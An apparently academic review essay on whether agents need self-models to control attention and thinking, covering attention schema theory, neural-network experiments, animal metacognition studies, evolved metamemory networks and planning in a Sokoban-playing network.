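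The good regulator theorem doesn't establish the stronger version, because it shows at most that a controller needs a signal, while an attention schema is supposed to describe and predict the state of attention. In Wentworth's repaired theorem and the buffer without a gauge, the agent does need more than a signal, but only because it can't look up the state it needs. Applying these results to attention is an inference, but they suggest that a controller needs a model when it can't otherwise tell where attention is. An experimenter can test this by making the position of attention easier or harder for the controller to detect.

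### The separate claim about consciousness

Attention schema theory is better known as an explanation of consciousness, but one can accept its argument about control and reject that explanation. The schema is a simplified model of attention that leaves out neurons and synapses, because the brain does not need those details to direct attention. A person whose brain relied on this model would describe attention as an invisible power to take hold of things. According to the theory, people who say they are aware of an apple are describing what the schema represents.

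Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, suggests calling the result a caricature, since it distorts something real. He adds that people can report only what their brains encode. Everyone's brain has a complicated pattern of blood flow, but nobody can introspect it, because as far as anyone knows the brain doesn't encode it in a form that thought can use. Likewise, an agent that has attention doesn't necessarily have a model of it.

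Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, separate two steps in the theory. The first uses the observation that people control their attention to a thing better when they are aware of it to support the hypothesis that the brain models attention. The second uses that model to explain what people say about their experience. They warn that evidence for the first step doesn't automatically support the second. A sketchy model of attention might explain why people describe awareness vaguely, but critics of the theory have pointed out that it doesn't yet explain why experience seems irreducible to anything physical.

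The two claims are harder to separate in the human evidence. In McCormick's 1997 experiment, people knew that a target usually appeared on the opposite side from a cue. When they reported seeing the cue, they were faster at identifying targets on the opposite side. When they didn't, they were faster at the cue's own location, as if the cue had drawn their attention and they couldn't redirect it. Supporters infer that control fails without awareness because the schema is missing or wrong. But the result is evidence for a schema only if awareness depends on one, which is the claim about consciousness. Thorat and Chopra also note that people who reported seeing the cue may just have had better information about where it was.

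A 2006 experiment by Tsushima and colleagues partly avoids this second difficulty. People picked out digits from a rapid stream of letters while dots moved in the background. When 5 percent of the dots moved together, too few for people to tell the direction, performance dropped sharply. When 20 percent moved together, enough for people to tell the direction, performance recovered, apparently because people could suppress the distraction. Thorat and Chopra consider this result particularly informative, though they allow that the stronger signal might trigger the suppression by itself, with awareness accompanying it but not causing it.

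With an artificial network, an experimenter can add or remove information about attention directly and needn't decide what awareness is.

### An agent with a built-in schema

Wilterson and Graziano built their catch-playing network to test directly whether a model helps. It had three layers of 200 artificial neurons and a memory of everything it had seen in the current game. Five copies were trained separately with the second grid, which marks the position of the noise-free window. They learned to keep the window on the ball in about 85 percent of time steps, for a score of about 3.5 out of a possible 5. Copies that never had the second grid reached about 54 percent, a score of about 0.4, after the same 150,000 games. Performance also collapsed when Wilterson and Graziano trained a network with the second grid and then blanked that grid.

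Wilterson and Graziano argue that the network without the second grid still had the information it needed, because the window is the only patch of the first grid without noise, and a network could in principle learn to find it. The second grid therefore supplied the position in a more convenient form. One might even have expected the extra 100 inputs to slow learning.

So an explicit estimate of attention made control much easier for this network to learn. The experiment can't show that control forces an agent to have such an estimate, because the designers supplied it and kept it accurate. Wilterson and Graziano concede that a larger network, or the same one with more training, might have learned to control its attention without it.

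Wilterson and Graziano also supplied only a small part of what the theory describes. The second grid gives the window's current position, which is an estimate, the second of the five grades. They argue that the network must also have learned how its moves shift the window and how the window affects its chances of reward. That would be a predictive model, but they infer this learning from how well the network played.

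### An agent that had to learn its schema

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) asked whether a similar agent would build the estimate for itself. They kept the second grid but disconnected it from the window. The grid still contained a black three-by-three-pixel square, but the agent now chose how it moved. At each step the square went down one row, either straight or shifted one column to the left or right, and the window moved by the same rules. The agent gained nothing directly by keeping the square and the window aligned. Piefke and colleagues also removed the memory of earlier frames.

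At the first noise setting, each pixel outside the window had an even chance of being black, and the trained agent tracked and caught the ball almost perfectly. The table compares this performance with that of the same agent after two kinds of interference and that of two agents trained differently.

| The square in the second grid | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
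| Moved by the agent, as it had learned | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Moved at random during testing | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Removed during testing | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Absent throughout training | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Hard-wired to copy the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |

Moving the square at random is a fairer test than removing it, because the agent had never seen an empty second grid. The fall from 3.74 to 0.93 shows that this agent depended on where it had put the square, but not that every agent would need one, since this agent had learned to rely on the square before the experimenters made it misleading. The agent trained without a square is better evidence of need, and it also did badly. However, it never reached the standard that Piefke and colleagues set for the others, so they stopped its training after a similar number of rounds to theirs.

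They then trained separate networks to work out the window's position from what the agent could see. The networks were right 60 percent of the time with the ordinary grid alone and 81 percent with the second grid added. A random guess among the 64 possible positions would be right 1.6 percent of the time.

Some arithmetic shows why the ordinary grid isn't enough. When the window is on the ball, it contains exactly one black pixel. Nine noisy pixels will look like that by chance with probability

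$$9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^9 = \tfrac{9}{512},$$

or 1.8 percent. The chance is much higher for patches that partly overlap the window, since some of their pixels are clear. Over all the possible positions, there will on average be at least one false window.

This also explains why the square didn't have to be accurate. The agent's square was often some distance from the window, yet the agent did as well as one with a hard-wired copy. If one clear patch appears around column 2 and another around column 7, a square near column 3 is enough for the agent to choose between them. The square only has to supply information the agent can't get from the rest of its input.

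Piefke and colleagues repeated the experiment at five noise levels. Moving the square at random did the most damage at intermediate noise, with a peak at 0.5. When every pixel outside the window was black, the square hardly mattered because the window was obvious. The square contributed most to locating the window at a noise level of 0.25, so the two peaks match only approximately, and the team trained only one agent at each level. Still, the results are what one would expect from the control theorems, since the agent benefits from an estimate of its own attention when attention matters and the agent can't easily see where it is.

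### How much of the schema the agent built

The experiment's design accounts for part of the schema's accuracy. The square had the size and shape of the window, and Piefke and colleagues placed it on the window at the start of every game. Both then moved down one row at a time, so the square was a fair guide to the window's position, and nearly a schema, before the agent had learned to use it. A network could read the window's position from the square 40 percent of the time when the square moved at random, and 61 percent of the time when the trained agent moved it. Training therefore accounts for the rise from 40 to 61 percent, which is much smaller than the rise from 1.6 to 61 percent.

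It is also unclear whether the square tracked *attention*. A tracking score of 3.74 means that the window was on the ball in about 97 percent of steps, so a rough record of the ball's position would have revealed the window's position almost as well as a record of the window itself. A record of the ball would be a memory of the world, not a self-model. The decoding tests concern only the window, so they don't rule this out. Forcing the window off the ball could show which of the two the square followed.

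The decoding networks had the same four-layer architecture as the agent's own network. Their success shows that a network like the agent's could compute the window's position from its input, but the agent might use the square in some other way. Li and colleagues' criteria for a learned model would require a much simpler probe of the agent's internal activity.

The agents also differed in memory. Wilterson and Graziano's agent could look back over the whole game. The agent in the 2024 study couldn't, so the square was one of the few places where it could keep anything from one step to the next. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a memory or a larger network might get less benefit from a schema. Such an agent might also build a schema hidden in its memory, so a smaller benefit from the square wouldn't prove that it had no self-model.

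At the highest noise level, moving the square at random did little harm, but the learned square still revealed more about the window than a random one did. Something like a schema had formed although the agent barely used it, so training may produce self-models that agents don't need.

Piefke and colleagues propose the natural next experiment, which is to give the agent a spare resource with no built-in structure. The vision system *FoAViS* comes somewhat closer to this, because its designers put no marker for its gaze in its memory. But the trace that formed there is about past glimpses, and nobody has shown that the system uses it to predict anything about its attention.

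### Reading another agent's attention

Graziano and his colleagues say the schema should help an agent predict others as well as control itself, because what people attend to influences what they do next. If that is right, an agent might benefit from a self-model even when controlling its own attention is easy.

Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, looked for such a benefit in two cooperative games. In one, a team of agents with limited views tried to avoid wandering ghosts, and in the other, two agents cleaned a maze. Liu and colleagues compared five ways of connecting an attention mechanism to a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In the version meant as an attention schema, the recurrent network learned to predict the attention mechanism's output and could switch off parts of the mechanism. This version did best,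 but Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal. The scores also don't show that agents predicted one another, because an agent that used its own attention better might avoid more ghosts without predicting its partners' behavior.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested more directly how well networks predict others. Their networks used the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and learned to sort pictures into two kinds, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. For the networks with a schema, predicting their own attention counted for 5 percent of the training objective. A receiver network was then given records of how a sender network had distributed its attention, and had to tell genuine records from scrambled ones. Guessing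 would be right 50 percent of the time.

| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender with schema** | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| **Sender without** | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the receiver a schema raised accuracy by 6 percentage points on average, while giving the sender one raised it by 22. A schema therefore mainly made a network's attention easier for other networks to read. It did not significantly change how well a network sorted pictures, the task its attention served. That counts against the idea that a model of attention generally improves control, although telling golf balls from garbage trucks may have been too easy a task to show much improvement.

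In another experiment, pairs of networks took turns colouring a picture and lost reward when they chose the same pixels. Pairs with two schemas earned 2.04 on average, pairs with one earned 1.91, and pairs with none earned 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more, while its partner continued to colour sparingly. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the network with the schema had become easier to predict, so the other could colour freely without choosing the same pixels.

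The results with attention records have another possible explanation. The schema networks had a component that set some of their attention scores to zero, and Farrell and colleagues recorded the scores after this step. The control networks had no such component. Zeros in a regular arrangement might be easy to tell from the same zeros scrambled, whether or not the network predicts its own attention. Testing a control network with that component but no self-prediction would show whether this explains the results.

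Premakumar and colleagues (2024) found independent evidence that self-prediction changes a network. In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, they trained networks on three classification tasks and also trained them to predict their own internal states. The networks became simpler. Their weights, the strengths of the connections between neurons, fell in a narrower range, and the effect was stronger when self-prediction counted for more in training. A network can make itself easier to predict by having simpler states, which may also help other observers. *Self prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, a post about this work, suggests that such networks could be easier for human overseers to understand.

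In all three studies, the designers put the self-model in, either as a component or as a training objective. The studies are evidence that a self-model can be useful for something other than control. None of them tests whether cooperation would lead networks to develop a self-model on their own.

### What followed the small networks

The experiments from 2021 to 2024 used small networks on ten-by-ten grids, simple games and sets of a few thousand pictures. Later researchers have mostly built schemas into larger systems. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) added a module to each attention layer of transformers that classify images. The module compresses the layer's attention scores into codes from a limited list, reconstructs the scores from them, and adds the result to the original scores. Because the codes vary with the state of attention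 and change it, they meet the definition of a self-model at a low grade. The module isn't trained to predict where attention will go next.

The transformers with the module classified images better than those without it. Accuracy rose most, from 79 to 97 percent, when one network had to answer two different questions about clusters of dots. The gain was less than one percentage point in the same kind of test on a mixture of photographs and house numbers, and in most tests with a small language model, which had the module only in its last layer. The module made one image classifier more vulnerable to pictures that an attacker had subtly altered, but made another less vulnerable. Saxena and colleagues compared their networks with transformers that lacked the module and had nothing in its place, so extra capacity may explain part of the gain.

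*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) moves towards a richer self-model. Premakumar and colleagues' networks predicted their current internal states, whereas the 2026 method alters parts of a network's structure and trains the network to predict how such changes would affect its functioning. The network thus learns a predictive model of its own computation, the third grade, which could in principle help it choose among changes to itself. But it is trained explicitly to learn this model, so this too shows that a network can learn one and leaves open whether good control would produce it.

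A claim about today's large language models would count for much more if correct. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* that the largest models have come to monitor and adjust their own attention without anyone designing them to. They also say that the earlier experiments consistently showed better cooperation, which is inaccurate because the agents in the 2021 and 2024 catch games played alone. They acknowledge that current methods for studying what models know about themselves depend on honest self-reports, which could just repeat what people have written about minds. They propose a test that disturbs a candidate variable inside a model and checks whether the model's priorities and its self-reports both shift as predicted.

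## Controlling one's thinking without a model of oneself

Supporters of the attention schema think that an agent controls its attention badly without a model of it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and the psychologist David Williams argued in 2022 that people and animals control some of their thinking without a model of their own minds. They distinguish two kinds of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Model-based* metacognition uses at least a simplified model of the thinker's own mind. For example, a student uses such a model when she revises formulas last because she knows she forgets them faster than stories. *Model-free* metacognition uses a signal that represents one of the agent's mental states or processes, but no model of the agent's mind.

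### What a signal can do on its own

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, use curiosity as one example. They describe it as an emotion whose content is a question about the world, such as *what that is*. It starts when an animal fails to recognise something, and makes the animal approach, look more closely or keep watching until it has an answer. The signal carries one bit, that the answer is unknown, and controls attention and exploration. Pigeons will give up part of a food reward to find out a few seconds early whether the food is coming, although knowing doesn't make it more likely to come.

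A failed memory search works similarly. A hungry bird that stores food may search its memory for the location of a stash and start to forage if nothing comes to mind. The switch from remembering to looking depends only on a signal that the search found nothing. The bird doesn't need to know why the search failed or how good its memory usually is.

According to Carruthers and Williams, the sense of mental effort is a quantity that represents how heavily the agent is using its executive resources, such as working memory and deliberate attention. It controls whether the agent starts a demanding task or continues with one. An animal can use it to switch from a tiring task to an easier one without any concept of working memory.

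On the five-grade scale, curiosity and the failed search provide signals, and the sense of effort provides an estimate. Carruthers and Williams seem to have changed their minds about the signals. In 2019 they held that curiosity-like states respond to ignorance without representing it, but by 2022 they thought these states involve a representation with the content *unknown*. The bird behaves the same way on either account, but its signal depends on what is in its memory, not on where the food is. The failed search therefore gives the bird a very slight self-model.

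### Animals that decline hard questions

Much of the evidence about animals comes from experiments in which the animal can decline a trial. Typically, a macaque sees a patch of pixels and chooses one of two symbols to classify it as dense or sparse. A correct answer earns a reward, and a wrong one leads to a time-out before the next trial. The macaque can instead choose a third symbol, which skips to the next trial. Most macaques choose this symbol more often as the classification gets harder.

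*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton, 2018) describes a version for memory, in which the monkey can take a test for a large reward or decline it for a small but guaranteed one. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024) reports that rhesus monkeys tend to decline after long delays and when the experimenters haven't shown them anything to remember.

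In other experiments the monkey bets on an answer it has already given. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox, describes one by Kornell, Son and Terrace. Each rhesus monkey saw six pictures, then a screen of nine, and had to touch the one that had been among the six. A random touch would be right 11 percent of the time. The monkey then chose between two icons. One gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

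Results from capuchin monkeys show how much depends on the stakes. Capuchins made no sensible use of the decline symbol when there were two possible answers, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. But a capuchin that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Suppose a time-out is as bad as losing half a reward, and declining is worth zero. The guess is then worth

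$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

of a reward, so a capuchin with no idea of the answer should guess. In 2016 Beran and colleagues gave capuchins six items to choose from, which reduced the success rate of guessing to below 20 percent. With a chance of one in six, a guess is worth $\tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{4}$, and declining is better. The capuchins now began to decline the hard trials. An animal that never declines may therefore have a perfectly good signal of its own uncertainty and no reason to use it.

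### The explanation by reward learning

A monkey might decline middling patches only because they have often led to time-outs. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, argues that this kind of simple reinforcement learning explains the results.

Experimenters have tried to rule this out by removing the opportunity to learn. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, gave monkeys feedback only after a whole block of trials, and in a rearranged order, so that no reward directly followed the answer that earned it. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials, although Le Pelley thinks reinforcement learning can explain this result too. Rosati and Santos (2016), in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested 120 monkeys on a single decision each. The monkeys watched a person hide food in an apparatus made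 of one or two tubes. Those that saw where the food went tended to search there, while those whose view was blocked tended to look first into the middle, where they could check both hiding places. With only one decision each, the monkeys could not learn during the experiment, but they may have learned much earlier in life to look before reaching.

Proust accepts that animals learn from reward but thinks that they learn about their own processing. Her strongest evidence is an experiment by Kepecs and Mainen, in which rats identified the main component of a mixture of smells. The reward for a correct choice came several seconds later, and a rat could give up waiting and start again. Rats sometimes chose correctly and sometimes incorrectly when given the same mixture, and they were more likely to give up after an incorrect choice. About 20 percent of the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex,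 a region at the front of the brain, predicted whether the choice had been correct. Their activity followed accuracy, not expected reward. Proust concludes that the rats can't have relied on a learned value of the smell, because the smell was the same in both cases.

That rules out learning about the smell itself, but perhaps not learning about the smell as the rat perceived it. Suppose patches of pixels have six equally common levels of density, where 1 to 3 count as sparse and 4 to 6 as dense. A monkey perceives the true level half the time, one level too low a quarter of the time, and one too high a quarter of the time. From experience, it learns how often each answer is rewarded at each *perceived* level. If it perceives a 2, "sparse" is always right. If it perceives a 3, "sparse" is right 75 percent of the time, and if it perceives a 4, "dense" is right 75 percent of the time.

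When this monkey sees a level-3 patch many times, it answers correctly if it perceives a 2 or a 3 and wrongly if it perceives a 4. The success rate it expects averages 83 percent on the trials it gets right and 75 percent on the trials it gets wrong. So a simple table of rewards makes the monkey more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, even about the same patch.

Such a table can't easily keep the chance of being right separate from what is at stake. In an experiment by Zakrzewski and colleagues, monkeys collected tokens for correct classifications and lost them all after a mistake. Before classifying a patch, they could bank their tokens, but doing so brought a time-out. If the time-out is as bad as losing half a token, a monkey with a 75 percent chance of being right should bank once it holds more than two tokens, and a monkey that is certain should never bank. Proust reports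 that the monkeys banked heavily when they were uncertain, and infers that they combined their uncertainty with the risk to their tokens. A learner could imitate this with a separate row for every number of tokens, but a single estimate of accuracy would work for all of them, so the result is evidence, though not proof, that the monkeys used such an estimate.

### About the task or about oneself

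Even if the monkey has such an estimate, the estimate may not be about the monkey itself. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, separates executive control, in which one process directs others, from representing mental states *as* mental states. He thinks the experiments are good evidence that animals have executive control. But a monkey in a memory test needs only a rule such as "take the test if that picture was on the screen". If a clear image of the picture comes to mind, it takes the test. It can use the memory without representing itself as having one. Similarly, a monkey facing a hard patch judges the risk of pressing "dense" by imagining the press, expecting it to fail, and finding that prospect unpleasant.

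People often say they declined because they felt uncertain, but according to Carruthers and Williams, people readily explain their behaviour this way afterwards, whether or not awareness of their uncertainty caused it. Carruthers had predicted that people who find it hard to represent mental states would still decline sensibly. He and Williams later tested this with Nicholson and others by comparing autistic adults, who on average have more difficulty representing mental states, with a matched group. The autistic adults were just as good at declining, but worse at judging their confidence in words. In both groups the two abilities were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence that declining doesn't depend on the self-knowledge people put into words, although Carruthers and Williams concede that it might use a separate kind of metacognition.

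Proust thinks an agent can control its thinking without a model of itself, and calls this procedural metacognition. In her account, the brain predicts success from how its processing is going, such as how soon activity starts and how coherent it is. This produces a feeling, such as confidence or familiarity, that guides the decision. The feeling doesn't represent what the agent is thinking about, and the agent doesn't need the concept of a thought. Proust adopts criteria proposed by the psychologist Robert Hampton, which exclude cues that an outside observer could also use, such as visible hesitation. Smith and colleagues (2019) recall an experiment in which a dolphin hesitated, slowed and wavered at certain pitches. A dolphin could learn to decline whenever it noticed itself wavering, and would then be monitoring its mind through its body.

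In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan doubts that Proust has shown that these feelings are about the agent at all. He takes up the psychologist Josef Perner's objection that an animal could decline a trial because it judges the trial to be difficult. That judgment is about the trial, just as "this room is hot" is about the room. Langland-Hassan adds that if any process that adjusts another counted as metacognition, swatting a fly would qualify, since the brain constantly predicts and corrects the body's movements.

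A trial's difficulty still depends partly on the agent. A memory test is hard for a monkey that saw the picture two minutes ago and easy for one that saw it just now, though the screen is the same. A signal of difficulty therefore carries information about both the agent and the task, which the agent may be unable to separate. *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019) cites an experiment in which monkeys' confidence partly reflected the picture. They were more confident about high-contrast images, although the contrast made no difference to their accuracy.

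The disagreement is easier to see when each position is matched to the five grades.

| Position | What guides a monkey that declines | The least that counts as metacognition |
|---|---|---|
| Carruthers | A forecast that answering will fail | Representing a mental state as a mental state, which in "I am uncertain" is also the fourth grade |
| Carruthers and Williams in 2022 | Probably the same forecast | A signal about a mental state, the first grade |
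| Proust | A graded feeling of confidence | An estimate of how well one's thinking is going, the second grade |

Carruthers's requirement doesn't quite match any grade, because an agent could represent something as a memory without representing it as its own. But nobody in this dispute claims that an agent needs more than an estimate to decline a hard trial. As far as the requirements for control are concerned, the rest of the dispute is mostly about which estimates should be called "metacognition". Langland-Hassan suggests that an agent with the concept of knowing might turn a judgement about a task into knowledge of itself by following the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you don't know the answer".

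### Why people say "I'm not sure"

If an animal can manage its uncertainty with an unlabelled signal, why do people also represent theirs explicitly? *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* (Shea, Boldt and colleagues, 2014) proposes that they do it to coordinate with other people. Within one brain, a learning process can connect any useful signal to whatever it should control. For example, a group of neurons might represent the length of a line by their average firing rate. The variation among them then indicates how reliable that representation is, and the brain can use this to decide how much weight to give the representation. But one person's learning process has no access to the signals in another person's head, so to coordinate, people have to turn some of their signals into a form they can communicate.

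A small calculation shows what they gain. Two people look for a faint shape and must give one joint answer, left or right. Each independently gets a clear view half the time. With a clear view a person is right 90 percent of the time, and otherwise has to guess. If they compare only their answers and toss a coin when they disagree, they are right 70 percent of the time, no better than either alone. If each can also say "I saw it clearly", they follow whoever did. They are then wrong more than 10 percent of the time only when neither had a clear view, and their overall accuracy is

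$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0.5 = 0.8.$$

One bit about each person's own perception raises the pair's accuracy by ten points. A person answering alone gains nothing from it, because the best answer is the same whatever the bit's value. Shea and colleagues cite experiments that support the general point, in which pairs made better perceptual decisions when they told each other how confident they were.

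They also say what would count against their view. If animals have explicit metacognition, they should be able to learn a reversed rule, in which seeking the reward pays off after decisions that feel doubtful and fails after decisions that feel certain. An agent in which confidence simply triggers reward-seeking would struggle to learn this rule. The reversal is therefore a good test of whether an agent can use a signal for new purposes.

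Shea and colleagues expect implicit control to suffer little when working memory is busy, but Hampton reports that in rhesus monkeys a competing task impairs judgements of uncertainty more than the judgements they are about. Declining a trial therefore seems to use general mental resources, which fits Carruthers's account, in which the monkey rehearses each action in working memory. This doesn't show that the monkey represents its uncertainty explicitly.

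### What a solitary agent would develop

Suppose the person looking for the shape works alone and can take a second look, which always gives a clear view. A right answer scores 1 point, and a second look subtracts 0.1. The average score is 0.7 for never looking again, $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ for always looking again, and 0.85 for looking again only after an unclear view. A solitary agent therefore does benefit from a signal about its own perception when extra computation lowers its score, but the signal only has to trigger the second look, and the agent gains nothing in this example from being able to report it.

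Agents often also have to decide how hard to think. *Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* models people as weighing the mental effort they expect to make against the confidence they expect to gain. Like estimating the value of a computation, this requires a prediction about one's own thinking, which is the third grade, unless practice has already reduced the decision to a rule.

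On Shea and colleagues' account, a solitary agent should develop signals and estimates, each connected to the process it controls, but no explicit representation of itself. The weak point is the assumption that learning within one agent can reach every useful signal. An agent's parts may exchange only limited messages, or the agent may have to store information for use after the original signal has gone. For example, the assistant that deletes its working and later has to decide whether to check the answer needs a stored estimate of its chance of error, for much the same reason that two people need to share theirs. This extends Shea and colleagues' argument beyond what they claim, and the stored estimate still needn't be labelled "mine" if only one agent reads it.

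Animals are poor subjects for testing this, because most of the species in these experiments live in groups. Artificial agents trained alone would be better. *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke) adapts an established experimental procedure for reinforcement-learning agents and for models that process images and text.

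### Whether flexible skill needs a model

The doctoral thesis *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) takes the other side. It uses ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition, to describe how people get better at controlling their attention, emotions and memory. A beginner learning to concentrate starts with explicit instructions, such as "when your mind wanders, return to the breath", and has to recall them each time. With practice, an if-then rule connects the cue (a wandering mind) directly to the response. The expert then responds quickly, with little effort and often without noticing.

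Conway-Smith nevertheless considers model-based metacognition essential to skill. Skill has three dimensions: how often one succeeds, how many different goals one can achieve, and how well one copes with unfamiliar circumstances. A model of one's own mind lets a person predict what a mental action will do and choose another when conditions change, whereas a model-free system repeats whatever has worked before.

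Some of the disagreement with Carruthers, Williams and Proust is about words. Conway-Smith reserves "metacognitive skill" for the pursuit of explicit goals about one's own mental states, so a monkey that declined every hard trial without error would still lack it. In the thesis's account, practised agents mostly control their thinking without recalling any instructions. The explicit model is mainly useful during learning, as the theorist's calculation was for the simulator whose best policy fits in a table.

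The claim about unfamiliar circumstances is more substantial. Suppose an agent can search its memory thoroughly, which takes two minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, or quickly, which takes half a minute and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If success earns 10 points and each minute deducts 1, the thorough search averages 7 points and the quick one 5.5. If the deduction rises to 3 points a minute, the thorough search averages only 3 points and the quick one 4.5. An agent that has stored each search's duration and success rate can switch at once, whereas one that has stored only the original averages will keep choosing the thorough search until enough disappointing results have changed them.

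Those stored facts are a small predictive model of the agent's own processes, so Conway-Smith is right that a model helps when conditions change in a way the agent hasn't met before. If the agent had met both costs in training, a table with a row for each would work just as well. This agrees with the theorems about competence at many tasks, in which variety makes an agent need more information. But the four numbers fall well short of the explicit, verbal knowledge of one's own mind that Conway-Smith means. The agent can use them without a concept of memory and without anything marking the searches as its own. It isn't clear which side of Carruthers and Williams's line they fall on, because a list of how long one's searches take and how often they work could count as a very simple model of a mind.

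## Networks trained to control their own memory and thinking time

Researchers can train artificial networks in isolation and inspect every connection afterwards. They can therefore test whether networks that benefit from controlling their memory or thinking learn to represent their own state without the help that designers gave in the attention-schema experiments.

### A network that declines a memory test

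Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022), in *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, gave small networks a version of Hampton's memory test for monkeys. The network first receives one of five patterns, each made of a single 1 and four 0s, and then blank patterns for a variable delay. In two thirds of trials, it can then decline the test for a reward of 0.3. In the rest, it must take the test. The test presents all five patterns one after another, and the network earns 1 for picking the original pattern and nothing otherwise.

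The networks contain standard neurons, which pass on activity, and modulatory neurons, which change how fast other connections learn (neuromodulation). A network can therefore change some of its own connections during a trial. Yamato and colleagues evolved populations of 300 networks for 1,000 generations, copying and mutating the most successful. One of their ten runs produced a network that met their strictest criterion for metamemory, the monitoring and control of one's own memory.

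At a delay of 40, this network declined about 74 percent of the tests when it had the choice. It was right in 81 percent of the tests it chose to take, compared with 35 percent of those it had to take. It would have been right in 20 percent of the tests it declined, the rate expected from guessing among five patterns. Its average reward was therefore about 0.43, compared with 0.35 for taking every test and 0.30 for declining every one.

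The most obvious outside cues can't explain these figures. The figures were much the same for all five patterns, so the network wasn't just avoiding a pattern that was hard for it. The delay was the same length in all these tests, so it can't explain the figures either.

The connections provide the stronger evidence. During the first phase, two modulatory neurons make the connections from the five inputs to a third, "core" modulatory neuron easy to change, and the signs of these connections come to match the pattern. The two neurons then cancel each other out, which protects the stored pattern until noise upsets the balance and the connections drift towards their minimum of $-10$. When the network has to choose, every input receives the same value, 0.25, which contains no information about the pattern, so the signal that reaches the core neuron depends on the stored connections.

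Suppose, for illustration, that an intact memory consists of one connection of $+10$ and four of $-10$, and that the signal announcing the choice adds 10. The core neuron receives

$$0.25\,(10 - 40) + 10 = 2.5.$$

If the positive connection has drifted to $-10$, the neuron receives $0.25 \times (-50) + 10 = -2.5$. A negative total makes the core neuron change the connections to the neuron that declines, and the network declines. The total would be 2.5 even if the one positive connection were in the wrong place, so in this illustration the network checks whether it has a memory but not whether the memory is correct.

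Yamato and colleagues helped with this through their design. In their earlier experiments, some networks declined whenever the pattern was hard to remember, and others responded to any large disturbance in their activity instead of to the memory. The researchers therefore added noise to every neuron to weed out fragile solutions. They also added the constant input, which they expected the networks to use for reading their own memory. Evolution still had to find a way to store the pattern and a use for the reading.

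On the five-grade scale, the network has a signal. Yamato and colleagues think it has more than that, because they regard the altered connections as a representation of the state of the memory, separate from the memory itself. They think this satisfies even Carruthers's demanding definition of metacognition. They also compare the core neuron's state to the model in Nelson and Narens's meta level, but that state only distinguishes "present" from "absent" and doesn't predict how the memory will change. Yamato and colleagues also describe a simpler network that could behave the same way by connecting the result of the memory check directly to the response, without the extra representation. The task therefore doesn't require that representation, and one success in ten runs is weak evidence that evolution tends to produce it.

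### Walking in circles to think

In the memory test, the experimenters let the network opt out. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that learned to control its thinking time without being given a way to do so. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network runs three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next. It loses 0.1 points for every move and can't stand still. Yet it sometimes walks in a cycle, back to where it started, without touching a box.

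What the network might gain from this depends on what it computes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a separately trained network of the same design. For each square, they used linear probes to read from the network's internal state the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together these directions make up a plan. The network extends this plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and revises routes that turn out to be blocked.

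The network also acts on this plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, and changed the network's internal state so that it represented the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer changed, compared with about 30 percent after random changes of similar size. Changes to the represented routes of boxes worked less often, in 56 to 81 percent of cases. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once these representations had formed.

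Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes to test whether walking in circles gives the network time to improve its plan. They measured the plan's quality by how well it matched the moves the agent later made. The match improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at comparable times outside cycles. Plans also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37.

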